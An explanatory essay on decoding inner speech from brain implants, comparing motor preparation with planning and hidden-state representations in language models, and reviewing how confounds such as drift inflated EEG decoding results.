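Kunz and colleagues also built a real-time decoder for inner speech. Participants T12, T15 and T16 saw a sentence on a screen and said it in their heads at their own pace, using whichever kind of inner speech they preferred. T15 eventually imagined moving his mouth while a well-known actor's voice came out. A neural network estimated the probability of each speech sound every 80 milliseconds, and a language model turned the estimates into words.

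The usual measure of success is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct sentence. With a 50-word vocabulary, the rate was 24% for T12, 14% for T15 and 33% for T16. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, it ranged from 26% to 54% for T15 and T16. These last tests used only 15 to 29 sentences each, so their rates are imprecise.

Decoders recognise attempted speech considerably better than inner speech. T12 had already taken part in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, which reports error rates for attempted speech of 9.1% with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% with a 125,000-word vocabulary. More recently, *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports over 99% word accuracy for the attempted speech of a man with ALS, also with a 125,000-word vocabulary. Kunz and colleagues trained separate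 decoders on attempted and inner speech using the same sentences. Attempted speech gave better results for T15 and T16, but the difference for T12 was inconclusive.

A decoder trained only on attempted speech also recognised inner speech better than chance in all three participants. This supports the idea of a shared code and is the reason for the privacy concern. However, the sentence could still be on the screen while the participant imagined it, as it was in a demonstration with T16. Since silent reading produces similar word patterns in the same areas, reading may have contributed to the result. Reading and inner speech would be hard to separate completely, because many people hear an inner voice when they read.

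### Why the trials had to be mixed

The strong correlations show that the seven words form the same arrangement in attempted and inner speech. They don't show whether the whole arrangement shifts between the two conditions, because Kunz and colleagues subtracted each condition's average before comparing them. Such a shift could help an implant recognise when its user is trying to speak.

The first experiment could not reliably detect a difference in firing between attempted and inner speech, because participants did one kind of speech per block and baseline firing drifts over a session. Suppose a neuron averages 20 spikes per second in a block of attempted speech and 14 in a block of inner speech. The difference of 6 could come from trying to speak or from drift between the blocks. Kunz and colleagues routinely subtracted each block's average to remove drift, but in a block design this also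 removes any real difference in average firing between the conditions.

They therefore ran a second experiment that randomly mixed attempted speech, inner speech and listening within each block, so drift affected all three about equally. If we ignore the listening trials for simplicity, the block average in the example would be 17. Subtracting it would leave +3 for attempted speech and −3 for inner speech, which preserves the real difference of 6.

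The mixed trials showed the same arrangement of words as before, smaller for inner speech, but they also revealed a clear gap between the two arrangements. Kunz and colleagues call the direction of this gap the motor-intent dimension. To compute it, they averaged all the attempted speech trials, whatever the word, to get one centroid, did the same for inner speech, and took the direction from one centroid to the other:

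v = (c_attempted − c_inner) / ‖c_attempted − c_inner‖.

Dividing by the distance between the centroids gives v a length of 1. The gap was about as large as the typical distance between two words in T12, T16 and T17, and larger in T15.

To see how much the dimension mattered, they removed it from each trial's activity x:

x_res = x − (x · v)v.

The term x · v measures how far the activity extends along v, and the formula subtracts that part. Suppose there are two neurons and two words. In attempted speech the words produce (3, 4) and (3, −4), and in inner speech they produce (−3, 2) and (−3, −2), so inner speech has the same arrangement at half the size. The centroids are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and v is (1, 0). Removing v leaves (0, 4) and (0, −4) for attempted speech, and (0, 2) and (0, −2) for inner speech. The sign of the second number still identifies the word, but only its size now distinguishes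 attempted from inner speech.

The real data showed a similar pattern. Kunz and colleagues trained decoders to identify both the word and the kind of speech, with and without the motor-intent dimension. Removing it had little effect on how often the decoders got the word right. But they became significantly worse at telling attempted from inner speech in all four participants, mostly because they confused the two versions of the same word. Overall performance remained fairly high, perhaps because the size difference was still there.

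The drop may be slightly exaggerated, because the centroids came from all the trials, including those used to test the decoder. Removing the dimension gives the two kinds of speech exactly the same average across the whole data set, so any chance difference between them in the training trials is balanced by an opposite difference in the test trials. This pushes the decoder towards wrong answers. Pollina and colleagues saw a related effect when they decoded real movements from the dimensions specific to imagined ones. Accuracy was 39.7%, below the chance level of 50%, which they attribute partly to using the same trials to find the dimensions and to test them.

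"Intent" may also be the wrong name for this dimension. In the mixed trials, T12 and T15 tried to say the words aloud and T16 mimed them, so all three could feel their mouths move, and T12 and T15 could also hear their own voices. The dimension could therefore reflect sensory feedback. T17's data are the best evidence against this explanation, since he had no control over his mouth or voice but showed the same gap. The dimension could also reflect effort, because trying to speak is more tiring than inner speech. An implant can use the signal either way, but if effort explains it, it is weaker evidence that the motor cortex represents an intention to speak.

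### Three arrows, one arrow, three lines

In the experiments so far, participants used inner speech because researchers told them to. Kunz and colleagues also tested whether they could detect inner speech that nobody had asked for. They showed T12 three arrows, such as up, right, up, which she had to remember during a delay before moving a joystick in those directions. The researchers expected her to remember the sequence by repeating the directions in her head.

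Decoders trained on activity from the last two seconds before the go cue had to distinguish sequences that differed in only one arrow, so chance was 50%. In the lower part of area 6v, accuracy was above chance for all three positions. This activity could have been planning for the hand movements, since it came from motor cortex, appeared before the movements and was specific to them, but it could also have been a response to the arrows on the screen.

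Two more tasks tested these alternatives. In one, T12 saw a single arrow, which is easy to remember without words. In the other, she had to copy a drawing of three connected lines from memory, and Kunz and colleagues expected her to remember it as a picture.

| Task | Arrows on the screen | Sequence of hand movements | Inner speech expected | Directions decodable in lower 6v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
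| Three arrows | yes | yes | yes | yes, at all three positions |
| One arrow | yes | no | no | no |
| Three drawn lines | no | yes | no | no |

If the activity were a response to arrows, or preparation for a single hand movement, the direction should have been decodable in the one-arrow task. If it were preparation for a sequence of movements, the directions should have been decodable in the line task.

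A failure to decode is weak evidence on its own, because a decoder can fail for many reasons, such as too few trials. But T12 had another array higher up in area 6v, where neurons respond to hand movements. Decoders for that array performed similarly in all three tasks, most clearly for the first movement. The control tasks therefore produced decodable activity about the coming movement where one would expect it.

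The tasks still differed in more than one way, since one involved a joystick and another a pen, so Kunz and colleagues also kept the task the same and changed only the instructions. T12 saw three arrows and, after a delay, drew lines in those directions. One version told her to remember the directions using inner speech, and the other told her to picture them and suppress any inner speech. She made no mistakes in either version, but the directions were easier to decode at all three positions when she used inner speech. In that version, decoders trained on her attempts to say the direction words also performed above chance on her neural activity during the delay.

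Together, these results are good evidence that T12 silently named the directions to remember them in the three-arrow task, and that this is why the activity predicted her hand movements. The evidence from T16 is weaker because the effects appeared only after the go cue and only for the first direction. Neither participant's strategy could be observed directly, so the argument also assumes that they followed the instructions.

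Kunz and colleagues also found signs of inner speech when participants silently counted shapes. They then asked T15 and T16 to think about things such as a favourite film quotation. The decoder produced an average of 22.3 words for T15 and 9.3 for T16, compared with 5.8 and 4.6 when they tried to clear their minds. Most of the output was gibberish, and the researchers did not publish it because they couldn't tell whether it matched the participants' thoughts. Frank Willett, the study's senior author, says in an interview with Goldman (2025), *Study of promising speech-enabling interface offers hope for restoring communication*, that current implants cannot accurately decode unconstrained inner speech, and that any that leaked into the output would probably be garbled.

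### Keeping inner speech private

Kunz and colleagues tried two ways of preventing such leaks. The first is for implants that decode attempted speech. Normally, developers train these decoders only on attempted speech, labelled with its speech sounds. Kunz and colleagues added inner-speech sentences to the training data and labelled them all as silence. In tests on recorded data, the decoder recognised attempted speech about as well as before and produced almost nothing during inner speech.

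They have not yet tested this method in real time. The attempted and inner sentences also came from separate blocks, so the decoder may have benefited from other differences between the blocks. Subtracting block averages should remove the simplest of these. The mixed word trials are better evidence that a decoder can use a real difference between attempted and inner speech.

The second method is for implants meant to decode inner speech. The system displays nothing until the user says a password in their head. T12 used "chittychittybangbang", which is easy to recognise and unlikely to come up by accident. In a real-time test, she said 40 sentences in her head, once with the password and once without, and the system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials. It was much worse at decoding what followed the password, with a word error rate of 43% even though the vocabulary had only 50 words.

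The test is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how often the lock would fail in daily life. Half of the trials included the password, and the 95% confidence interval includes error rates of up to about 7%. Someone wearing an implant all day might have thousands of private thoughts for each time they wanted to unlock it, so even a low rate of accidental unlocking could matter.

### Inner speech outside the motor cortex

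Inner speech can also be decoded from the supramarginal gyrus, a region further back in the brain that contributes to language and grasping. In *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, Wandelt, Bjånes and colleagues (2024) recorded from this region in two people with tetraplegia who could speak normally. They used six real words, such as *spoon* and *cowboy*, and two invented ones, *nifzig* and *bindip*. In each trial, the participant saw or heard a word, waited half a second, said it internally, waited again, and then said it aloud.

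In real time, decoders identified the inner word with an average accuracy of 79% for one participant, after 16 to 20 training examples per word, and 23% for the other. Chance was 12.5%. The second participant had fewer electrodes in that area and fewer neurons that distinguished between words. The surgeons had chosen the implant sites for grasping rather than language, so neither figure is a good guide to what a typical patient could expect.

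The decoder might have picked up lingering activity from the cue, since the participant had just seen or heard the word. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because accuracy was significantly higher during inner speech than during the delay just before it. Small mouth movements were another possible explanation. Wandelt and colleagues also recorded from the somatosensory cortex, where activity rose when the participants spoke aloud but not during inner speech. This makes large movements unlikely, but the electrodes were in regions for the arm and hand, so they could have missed slight mouth movements.

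The first participant's results also suggest a shared code, because a decoder trained on his inner speech worked about as well on words he said aloud. It also worked on written cues, but less well on spoken ones. It may have worked on written cues because reading triggered inner speech, or because he pictured the written word during the inner speech period. In a separate session, Wandelt and colleagues asked him to imagine either the sound of a word or its written form, and they could decode both. He said imagining the sound felt more like what he had done before, which supports the first explanation but depends on his own report.

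The design also keeps slow drift from explaining differences between inner and spoken words, because every trial contained both. But participants always spoke aloud last, so a difference in average activity could reflect position in the trial. Randomly mixing the conditions, as in the second experiment by Kunz and colleagues, avoids both problems.

### What stops the words from coming out?

The simple null-space account doesn't easily explain how inner speech can be a weaker copy of attempted speech without moving the muscles. If muscle activity is a weighted sum of cortical activity, halving the strength of the word pattern should halve its effect on the muscles, not remove it. Kunz and colleagues discuss three possible explanations, but their data don't distinguish between them.

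One possible explanation is a threshold, where the muscles, or the cells that drive them, might respond only when the pattern is strong enough. Inner speech produces a weaker pattern, which fits this explanation, but the boundary may not be sharp. *Mu rhythm motor–auditory delay in imagined speech mirrors overt speech timing* reports electrical signals from the jaw and lips when a participant only imagined syllables, about a tenth as large as when the same person spoke aloud. *Inner Speech Engages the Speech Motor System in a Graded Manner* (Slivac, Schroën and Trettenbrein, 2026) also presents evidence from facial muscles that inner speech engages the motor system to varying degrees. According to *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, activity in these areas rises with how loud the inner speech feels. If a threshold were the whole explanation, inner speech that felt loud enough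 should move the mouth.

Alternatively, the motor-intent dimension might act as a gate that lets the word pattern reach the muscles only when the person is trying to speak. This would resemble the gain that Darlington and Lisberger proposed for eye movements, where one signal determines how strongly another affects the output. The dimension was active in T17 even though he could not make speech movements, but because of his paralysis, we can't tell whether that activity would have let the word pattern reach his muscles.

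The gate could also lie further downstream. The shared pattern might then represent a goal, such as how the word should sound or feel, and other motor areas would control whether the person acts on it. This would help explain why hearing or reading a word produces a similar pattern. It would also mean the recorded activity is further from the muscles than the term "motor cortex" suggests.

Removing the motor-intent dimension from recordings can't show whether activity along it moves the speech muscles, because the removal changes the decoder's input without changing brain activity. A direct test would shift activity along that dimension while a person with working speech muscles uses inner speech, and measure whether the muscles respond.

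## What would separate preparation from execution in a language model?

Unlike a monkey waiting for a go cue, a language model has no natural delay period. It predicts the next token at every position, and anything in its hidden state may be there to help with that prediction. Suppose a model has just written "The doctor picked up her". Representing a medical setting helps it predict *stethoscope*, but that setting also makes *patient* more likely in the next sentence. A probe could therefore predict *patient* better than chance even if the model had computed nothing to prepare for that sentence.

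### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two ways a model's earlier state could contain information useful for later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but may be useful later. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes what it needs for the next token, and the same information happens to be useful at later positions. Later tokens can depend on the earlier state in both cases, so an intervention on that state that changes a later word doesn't distinguish them.

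Wu and colleagues tried to separate them by changing how models learn. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Because attention lets later positions read earlier states, the loss at one position also depends on computations at earlier positions. If ℓ_j is the loss at position j, and θ_i stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i, the training signal is

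Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i.

The terms with j = i reward a computation for helping to predict the next token, and the terms with j > i reward it for helping to predict later ones. Wu and colleagues keep only the j = i terms in what they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier states, but training doesn't optimize them for use at later positions. The myopia gap, the extra loss of a myopic model compared with an ordinary one, measures how much pre-caching helps.

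They first tried a task that rewards pre-caching. A two-layer transformer received a random number x and a switch at each position. When the switch was off, the correct output was x. When it was on, the correct output was the sum of sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. The efficient solution is to compute each sine when its number arrives, although the current output never needs it. With the switch on 30% of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03. Always answering zero would give 1.26. The ordinary model still did far better (0.096 against 1.10) when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about 90% of the stored sines were never used. A linear probe found the sine in the ordinary model's first layer. The probe could not have computed it from x, because x and sin(10x) are almost uncorrelated.

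The results for natural language were very different. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a model that could not read earlier positions at all. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. They also trained a model that read the ordinary model's earlier states but was trained only to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, so the ordinary model gave up very little accuracy at the present position to help later ones. They concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do.

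An average over all tokens could still hide planning that matters only occasionally. If one token in a hundred depended on pre-caching and its loss rose by 2 without it, the average loss would rise by only 0.02. The gap also grew with size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. This is suggestive, but Wu and colleagues started from models that had already had ordinary training, so part of the gap could reflect how well models of different sizes adapted to the new training method.

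*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compresses the hidden states below the top layer into a code and measures how much information the code carries about later tokens. In models that learned artificial grammars, this information mostly concerned the next few tokens, while information about distant tokens remained comparatively high in models that learned to find long paths. This fits the idea that models look ahead when a task requires it, but the measure doesn't show whether the information was also useful for predicting the next token.

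### Is there an output-null space?

Changes in motor cortex can cancel out because it has far more neurons than the arm has muscles. A language model instead has fewer entries in its hidden state than tokens to score. In GPT-2, the matrix W_U turns the 768 entries of the top hidden state into 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. A change in the state that left every score the same would have to satisfy 50,257 equations with 768 unknowns, and normally only a change of zero does. Adding the same amount to every score would also leave the probabilities unchanged, but at most one additional direction in the hidden state can do this.

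Some directions nevertheless have very little direct effect on the scores. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) ranked directions by how strongly W_U responds to them and called the weakest 5% "dark". These are the most obvious candidates for an output-null space, but activity there can still affect the output because the model rescales its hidden state to a standard size before computing the scores, a step called LayerNorm. Suppose the state has a length of 3, all of it along a direction that favours *night* over *day*. After rescaling to a length of 1, it gives *night* a lead of 2 points, or a probability of 88% if these are the only candidates. If the model adds 4 units in a null direction at right angles, the length becomes 5, and rescaling shrinks the *night* part to 0.6, its lead to 1.2 points and its probability to 77%.

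*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in GPT-2 and LLaMA 2 that work this way. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing three of these neurons from GPT-2 Medium reduced the uncertainty of its predictions by over 3% but changed its loss by only 0.1%. In a version of the model without LayerNorm, removing them changed neither. The neurons resemble the gain that Darlington and Lisberger proposed for eye movements, because they affect how strongly the model favours a word without changing which word it favours.

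Looking for null directions of W_U is also a problem because W_U reads the top layer, while attention at later positions reads only the layers below it. The top vector can therefore affect later words only through the chosen token. Anything the model prepares silently must be in a lower layer, where a null direction of W_U can still affect the current output, because the remaining layers can convert it into a direction that W_U reads.

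In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) gave models 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again, which models normally copy almost perfectly. They swapped the dark parts of the hidden states between sequences at four consecutive layers. For many choices of layers, Qwen3-8B's copying accuracy fell almost to zero. As a control, they swapped other directions, chosen to do equal damage to predictions of ordinary text, and copying remained largely intact. Copying only requires the model to choose the next token, so the dark directions of these layers are not output-null.

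In another test, Kuleshova and colleagues used passages that contradicted well-known facts. Qwen3-8B preferred the passage's answer 88% of the time, but this fell to 22% when they shuffled the dark parts between positions and to 81% with the control. In Llama-3.1-8B, shuffling reduced the rate from 83% to 65%, and the control didn't reduce it. Neither model got much worse at recalling facts without a passage. The dark directions seem to help models use context, which a plan might also require. But the experiment doesn't separate effects on the next token from effects on later ones.

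### Effects that travel through attention

Defining preparation by its effects avoids the problem with layers. A direction in a hidden state is output-null if moving the state along it barely changes the probabilities for the next token. An output-null direction is also preparatory if the same move changes a later token while the tokens in between stay fixed, so that only attention can carry the effect.

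Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a tool that could help to find such directions. Their Jacobian lens starts from the matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over t′ ≥ t.

Each derivative measures how much a small change in the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t alters the top state at position t′, with the text held fixed. Averaging the derivatives over a thousand prompts and applying W_U gives the words that a state generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The terms with t′ = t capture effects on the next token, and those with t′ > t capture effects on later tokens, which travel through attention. Separating these terms would give one set of directions that affect the next token and another that affect later ones, and the alignment index could measure their overlap.

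Gurnee and colleagues combine the terms because they want to find any word the model might say. They got qualitatively similar results using only the effects on the next token. This suggests that models represent a word in much the same way whether they are about to say it or may say it later, whereas a monkey's neural activity differs between preparing a reach and making it. However, the results could look broadly similar even if a small set of directions mattered only for later words.

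### An imposed delay

Researchers can also insert a delay before a model answers. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, asked two large models questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and put filler, such as a row of dots, before the answer. While the model processes the dots, the next token is nearly always another dot, and Mozart's age at death doesn't help to predict it. The filler is probably the closest equivalent of a delay period. It raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these questions from 54% to about 72%. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, reports a smaller improvement for Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics problems, from 45% to 51%, and notes that models from before 2024 had not benefited.

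An improvement in accuracy with filler doesn't prove that the model computes anything during the filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) finds that the effect depends on the type of filler, the task and whether the prompt includes worked examples. Some filler also changes how a model responds, making it write at length instead of giving a short answer.

Brauer and colleagues therefore applied W_U to the hidden states of intermediate layers, a method called the logit lens, to see which numbers scored highest. When a question asked for the sum of two facts, the first number appeared early in the filler and the second later. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

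To test whether the model used these states, they took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. For each pair, they replaced what attention reads at the dots in one run with what it reads there in the other. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The model could still read the original question, so a complete switch in every case would be surprising. In questions with two facts and 50 dots, replacing only the 12 positions where the first number was most readable produced 93% of the full effect, while replacing the other 41 had little effect.

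This is good evidence that the model stores useful results during the delay and that later positions read them through attention. Because the filler was fixed, the replacement experiment can't show whether the stored numbers would have interfered with the model writing the dots itself. But another model, Kimi K2.5, also benefited from filler it wrote itself, and its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots.

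The stored numbers meet the functional definition of pre-caching, but this doesn't show that training rewarded the model for preparing ahead. In ordinary text, an answer often follows its question immediately, so a model might learn to start answering as soon as it can. It could then keep doing so during filler that rarely appears in training. Wu and colleagues found more direct evidence about incentives in small models trained to multiply. Padding the numbers with extra zeros improved accuracy after ordinary training but reduced it after myopic training, which doesn't reward computation at one position for helping later ones. In that task, using the extra positions did seem to depend on that reward.

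### Thinking of one word while writing another

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Claude models could hold a word in mind while writing something unrelated. Lindsey instructed the model to copy a sentence and either to think about aquariums, for example, or not to think about them. To find a direction for the word, Lindsey recorded the model's hidden state when it was asked to talk about aquariums and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Lindsey then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the hidden states during copying. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

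On average, the word was more strongly present when the model was supposed to think about it. The difference typically appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the end. In Claude Opus 4.1, the word's presence had fallen to the level of unrelated words by the final layer. In the older Claude 3 models, it stayed above that level. Lindsey compares this to a "motor impulse" and calls the newer model's representation "silent" by comparison.

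Silence in this sense doesn't show that the thought is gone, because cosine similarity depends on everything else in the hidden state. If the *aquarium* part has a size of 3 in a vector of length 10, the similarity is 0.3. If the model adds a strong prediction of the next token and the length grows to 60, the similarity falls to 0.05, although the *aquarium* part hasn't changed. Lindsey suggests that something like this may happen in more capable models, because they are more confident about the next token. Comparing the probability of *aquarium* with and without the instruction would test more directly whether the thought reaches the output.

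The word also appears in the prompt, so the model might carry it forward automatically. Comparing this prompt with one that tells the model not to think about the word helps control for this, since both mention it. Lindsey also tried statements such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", which produced a much smaller difference or none. However, Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept can activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it.

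Their own version includes a case where the mention matters less. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through *crookedly*, the Jacobian lens showed *nine* in some layers, *seven* in later ones, and the rest of *crookedly* in the last few. Neither *nine* nor *seven* was in the prompt, so the model must have computed them before or while it copied the sentence. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) extends the finding to a model that also processes images. While the model wrote a fixed description of a photo, telling it to imagine another concept strengthened that concept more than telling it not to think about the concept, for 95–99% of concepts in the relevant layers.

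These experiments are closer to inner speech than to preparation, because the model is not supposed to say the word. Gurnee and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to a delayed action. They told the model that they might have implanted a thought and asked it to report what it noticed. While it read the request, they added the lens direction for *lightning* to its hidden states. In most trials with implanted words, the model named the word when its report reached the point of identifying the thought, and in the *lightning* example it did not write the word earlier. The implanted state thus had little effect on the words in between but a strong effect later. This shows that a model can use such a state when researchers supply it, but not that it normally creates one.

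A probe could report a word that the model is hardly using if it reads the concept from a part of the representation that has little effect on the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues split each concept's representation into two parts, one they could build from a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and replaced its choice with another. Swapping only the first part put the new word among the model's top five candidates in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

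### Silent plans and plans that shape the text

Motor preparation should not activate the muscles until the movement starts, whereas backward planning has to change the words before the planned one, as when planning to write *accountant* leads a model to write *an*. Requiring every plan to be output-null, meaning that it has no effect on the current output, would exclude this case. But if every plan had to affect earlier words, that would exclude an answer that the model computes while processing a row of dots.

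A small myopia gap also doesn't rule out backward planning. *Accountant* helps to predict *an* immediately, so even myopic training rewards representing *accountant*. Hanna and Ameisen make the related point that earlier work, including that of Wu and colleagues, focused on representations that don't help predict the next token.

They also show why W_U is a poor guide to whether a representation shapes the text. When they strengthened the features for a planned word such as *accountant* in Qwen3 models, the models became much better at choosing *an*. When they repeated the test with all other features frozen, so that the planned word could only affect the article directly, the effect was much weaker, and strengthening the features made the models worse about as often as better. Evidently, *accountant* influences *an* mostly through later features.

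The two kinds of plan therefore need different tests:

| | Silent plan | Plan that shapes the text |
|---|---|---|
| Words in between during the test | the researcher fixes them | the model writes them |
| Expected effect on those words' probabilities | little or none | words that suit the new ending become more likely |
| Expected effect on the later word | it changes through attention | it changes, partly because the words before it have changed |

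Fixing the words in between, as in the counting example, is a form of teacher forcing, which means making a model continue from a set text. In the couplet that ends in *night*, a researcher might replace the state at the line break with one from a poem that rhymes on *day*. But if the fixed words are "and hoped that dawn would end the", they already make *night* likely and could hide the effect of the new state. A neutral line such as "and then she thought about the" would be a fairer test because it fits either ending.

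The same plan can also have no effect on the text at one position and shape it at another. Almost any ending is compatible with *and* as the first word of the line, so a plan to end on *night* need not change that word. The planned ending may matter a great deal by the time the model produces *dawn*. An intervention that doesn't change the first few words could therefore still have found a plan of either kind.

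## Which unrelated signals have passed for decoded thought?

A decoder uses anything in the recording that correlates with the labels, whether or not the researcher intended it to. A confound is a variable that correlates with what researchers want to decode, so the decoder can detect the confound instead. Slow voltage drifts, vibrations from the voice and small eye movements have all been mistaken for perceptions, words or memories. Probing datasets have confounds too, and some of the tests that exposed confounds in brain recordings also work on language models.

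### Forty kinds of object in forty blocks

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. Spampinato and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification*, used it to identify which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. They reported 82.9% accuracy, where chance was 2.5%. Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in a critique of the result titled *Training on the test set?*, wrote that earlier work had reached 29% with only 12 kinds.

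Spampinato and colleagues showed six people 2,000 photographs each, for half a second per photograph. All 50 photographs of each kind came in a single 25-second block, followed by ten seconds of blank screen. The researchers trained a neural network on brain recordings from most of the photographs and tested it on recordings from others. No photograph was in both sets, but every test trial came from a block that had also supplied training trials.

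This matters because EEG voltages drift for reasons unrelated to what a person sees, such as changes in the skin. Suppose the voltage at one electrode averages 12 microvolts during the panda block and 15 during the canoe block. A decoder can then correctly label a new trial at 15.2 microvolts "canoe", even if the person's eyes were shut.

Li and colleagues first noticed that the decoders needed suspiciously little data. The original network still scored 92.9% when given a single millisecond of EEG from a random moment in each trial. The brain's response to a picture changes from moment to moment, so one sample should reveal very little about the picture. When they trained decoders on five of the people and tested them on the sixth, accuracy fell to chance. That result is weak evidence by itself, since two people's brains may respond differently to the same picture.

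They therefore repeated the experiment, once with the photographs in blocks and once with them in random order. *Confounds in the Data* (Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, 2022) reports these comparisons for six new participants and more types of decoder, including a newer network from the original group. The results below are for a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on recordings that were not filtered to remove slow drift.

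| Order of the photographs | Test trials | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| one kind per block | from the training blocks | kind of object | 99.9–100% |
| random | from the training blocks | kind of object | 2.5–3.6% |
| random | from the training blocks | block number | 99.8–100% |
| one kind per block | from another run in the same order | kind of object | 2.2–40.5% |
| one kind per block | from another run in a different order | kind of object | 2.7% and 3.3% |

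The third row is the relabelling test, in which each trial's label was its block number. Each block now contained a mixture of objects, so the labels had nothing to do with the pictures. The classifier still predicted the labels almost perfectly, but it could barely identify the objects on the same kind of recording. These results show that the block alone is enough to produce the original accuracy and that the objects contribute little or nothing.

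Testing on a separate run, so that no test trial shares a block with a training trial, isn't enough, as the fourth row shows. Accuracy varied greatly between participants, but for some it stayed far above chance. If pandas always come five minutes into the run, anything that changes in a similar way each time, perhaps the participant's alertness, can identify them. For one participant, accuracy was 27.7% between two runs with the same order but fell to about 3% when a third run used a different order. *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020) points out that this second confound also affects another laboratory's attempt to repair the design by training on one session and testing on another.

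Filtering out slow changes in voltage only partly solves the problem. Li and colleagues found that it cut the original network's accuracy on the original recordings from about 93% to about 30%. On the new recordings in random order, one type of network still identified the block with 19% to 84% accuracy after filtering, depending on the participant. Mixing the conditions at random is safer, so Kunz and colleagues did this when they compared attempted and inner speech.

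### The original group's reply

In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues accept that drift inflated the original figure, which came from recordings they had mistakenly left unfiltered. But their newer network still reached 48.8% accuracy when the signal was limited to between 55 and 95 cycles per second. They argue that drift is far too slow to appear in this range.

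Palazzo and colleagues also tested for drift directly, using the blank screens between blocks. They reasoned that a decoder relying on slow drift would label a blank period as the kind of object shown just before or after it. Chance was 5%, since two of the 40 answers counted as correct, and the decoders scored between 3.8% and 9.1%. When they repeated the relabelling test on their own recordings, the critics' type of network identified the block in 19.6% of trials, whereas the critics had reported 53% on theirs.

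Palazzo and colleagues blame the critics' procedure for the difference. Their own sessions lasted about four minutes, but the critics' lasted over 23, with no reported breaks. Bored participants may stop attending to the pictures, which would leave little in the recording except drift. The critics also trained a separate decoder for each participant. Palazzo and colleagues think that pooling data from several participants makes drift harder to exploit, because drift differs from person to person.

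The complaint about session length is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that the remaining 49% came from the objects. When Palazzo and colleagues themselves showed the photographs in random order, their decoders were also at chance on the correct labels. They attribute this to the design too, although their session lasted only eleven and a half minutes. The blank-screen test has a weakness, because a decoder trained on activity during pictures may not recognise the same period once the screen goes dark. Fast activity can also change slowly in strength. If someone tenses their jaw for half a minute, the muscles add fast activity to the EEG throughout.

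A later study of the same recordings makes the reply harder to defend. Abdelmagid, Yusuf and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroStream*, built a network that reached 71% on the fast activity with the usual split. They then held out 40 of the 240 blocks, one for each kind of object. The network had still trained on every person and every kind of object, but not on the person-object combinations in the test, and its accuracy fell below 1%.

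Random guessing should have been right 2.5% of the time. The lower score makes sense if the network had learned to recognise blocks. Suppose the canoe block is missing for the third participant. The blocks most similar to it are that person's other blocks, none of which is labelled "canoe", so the network will nearly always choose the wrong label.

Abdelmagid and colleagues also trained the network on 36 kinds of object and used it to process recordings for the other four. A simple classifier could then separate those four with 99% accuracy. This is not strong evidence of generalisation, because the classifier's own training and test trials came from the same blocks, so it could succeed as long as the network preserved the differences between blocks.

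These results show that a decoder can be 30 or 40 times better than chance without decoding any information about the object. EEG may still contain such information, since some of the decoders that Ahmed and colleagues tested on photographs in random order were slightly above chance, at up to 4.6%.

### The same picture in training and test

Random order doesn't help if the same pictures appear in both training and testing. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) examined another popular EEG dataset, in which ten people each saw 72 pictures from six categories, 72 times per picture. A decoder can learn a person's response to each picture and match it to a category, without learning anything that the pictures in a category have in common. Of 19 papers that used the dataset, at least 18 tested their decoders on pictures from the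 training set.

To measure the effect, Kilgallen and colleagues tested each decoder on new responses to pictures from its training data and on responses to pictures it had not been trained on. They estimate that the published decoders' accuracies were between 4.5% and 7.4% too high. The overestimate tended to be larger for decoders that seemed more accurate, so the confound also distorted comparisons between decoders.

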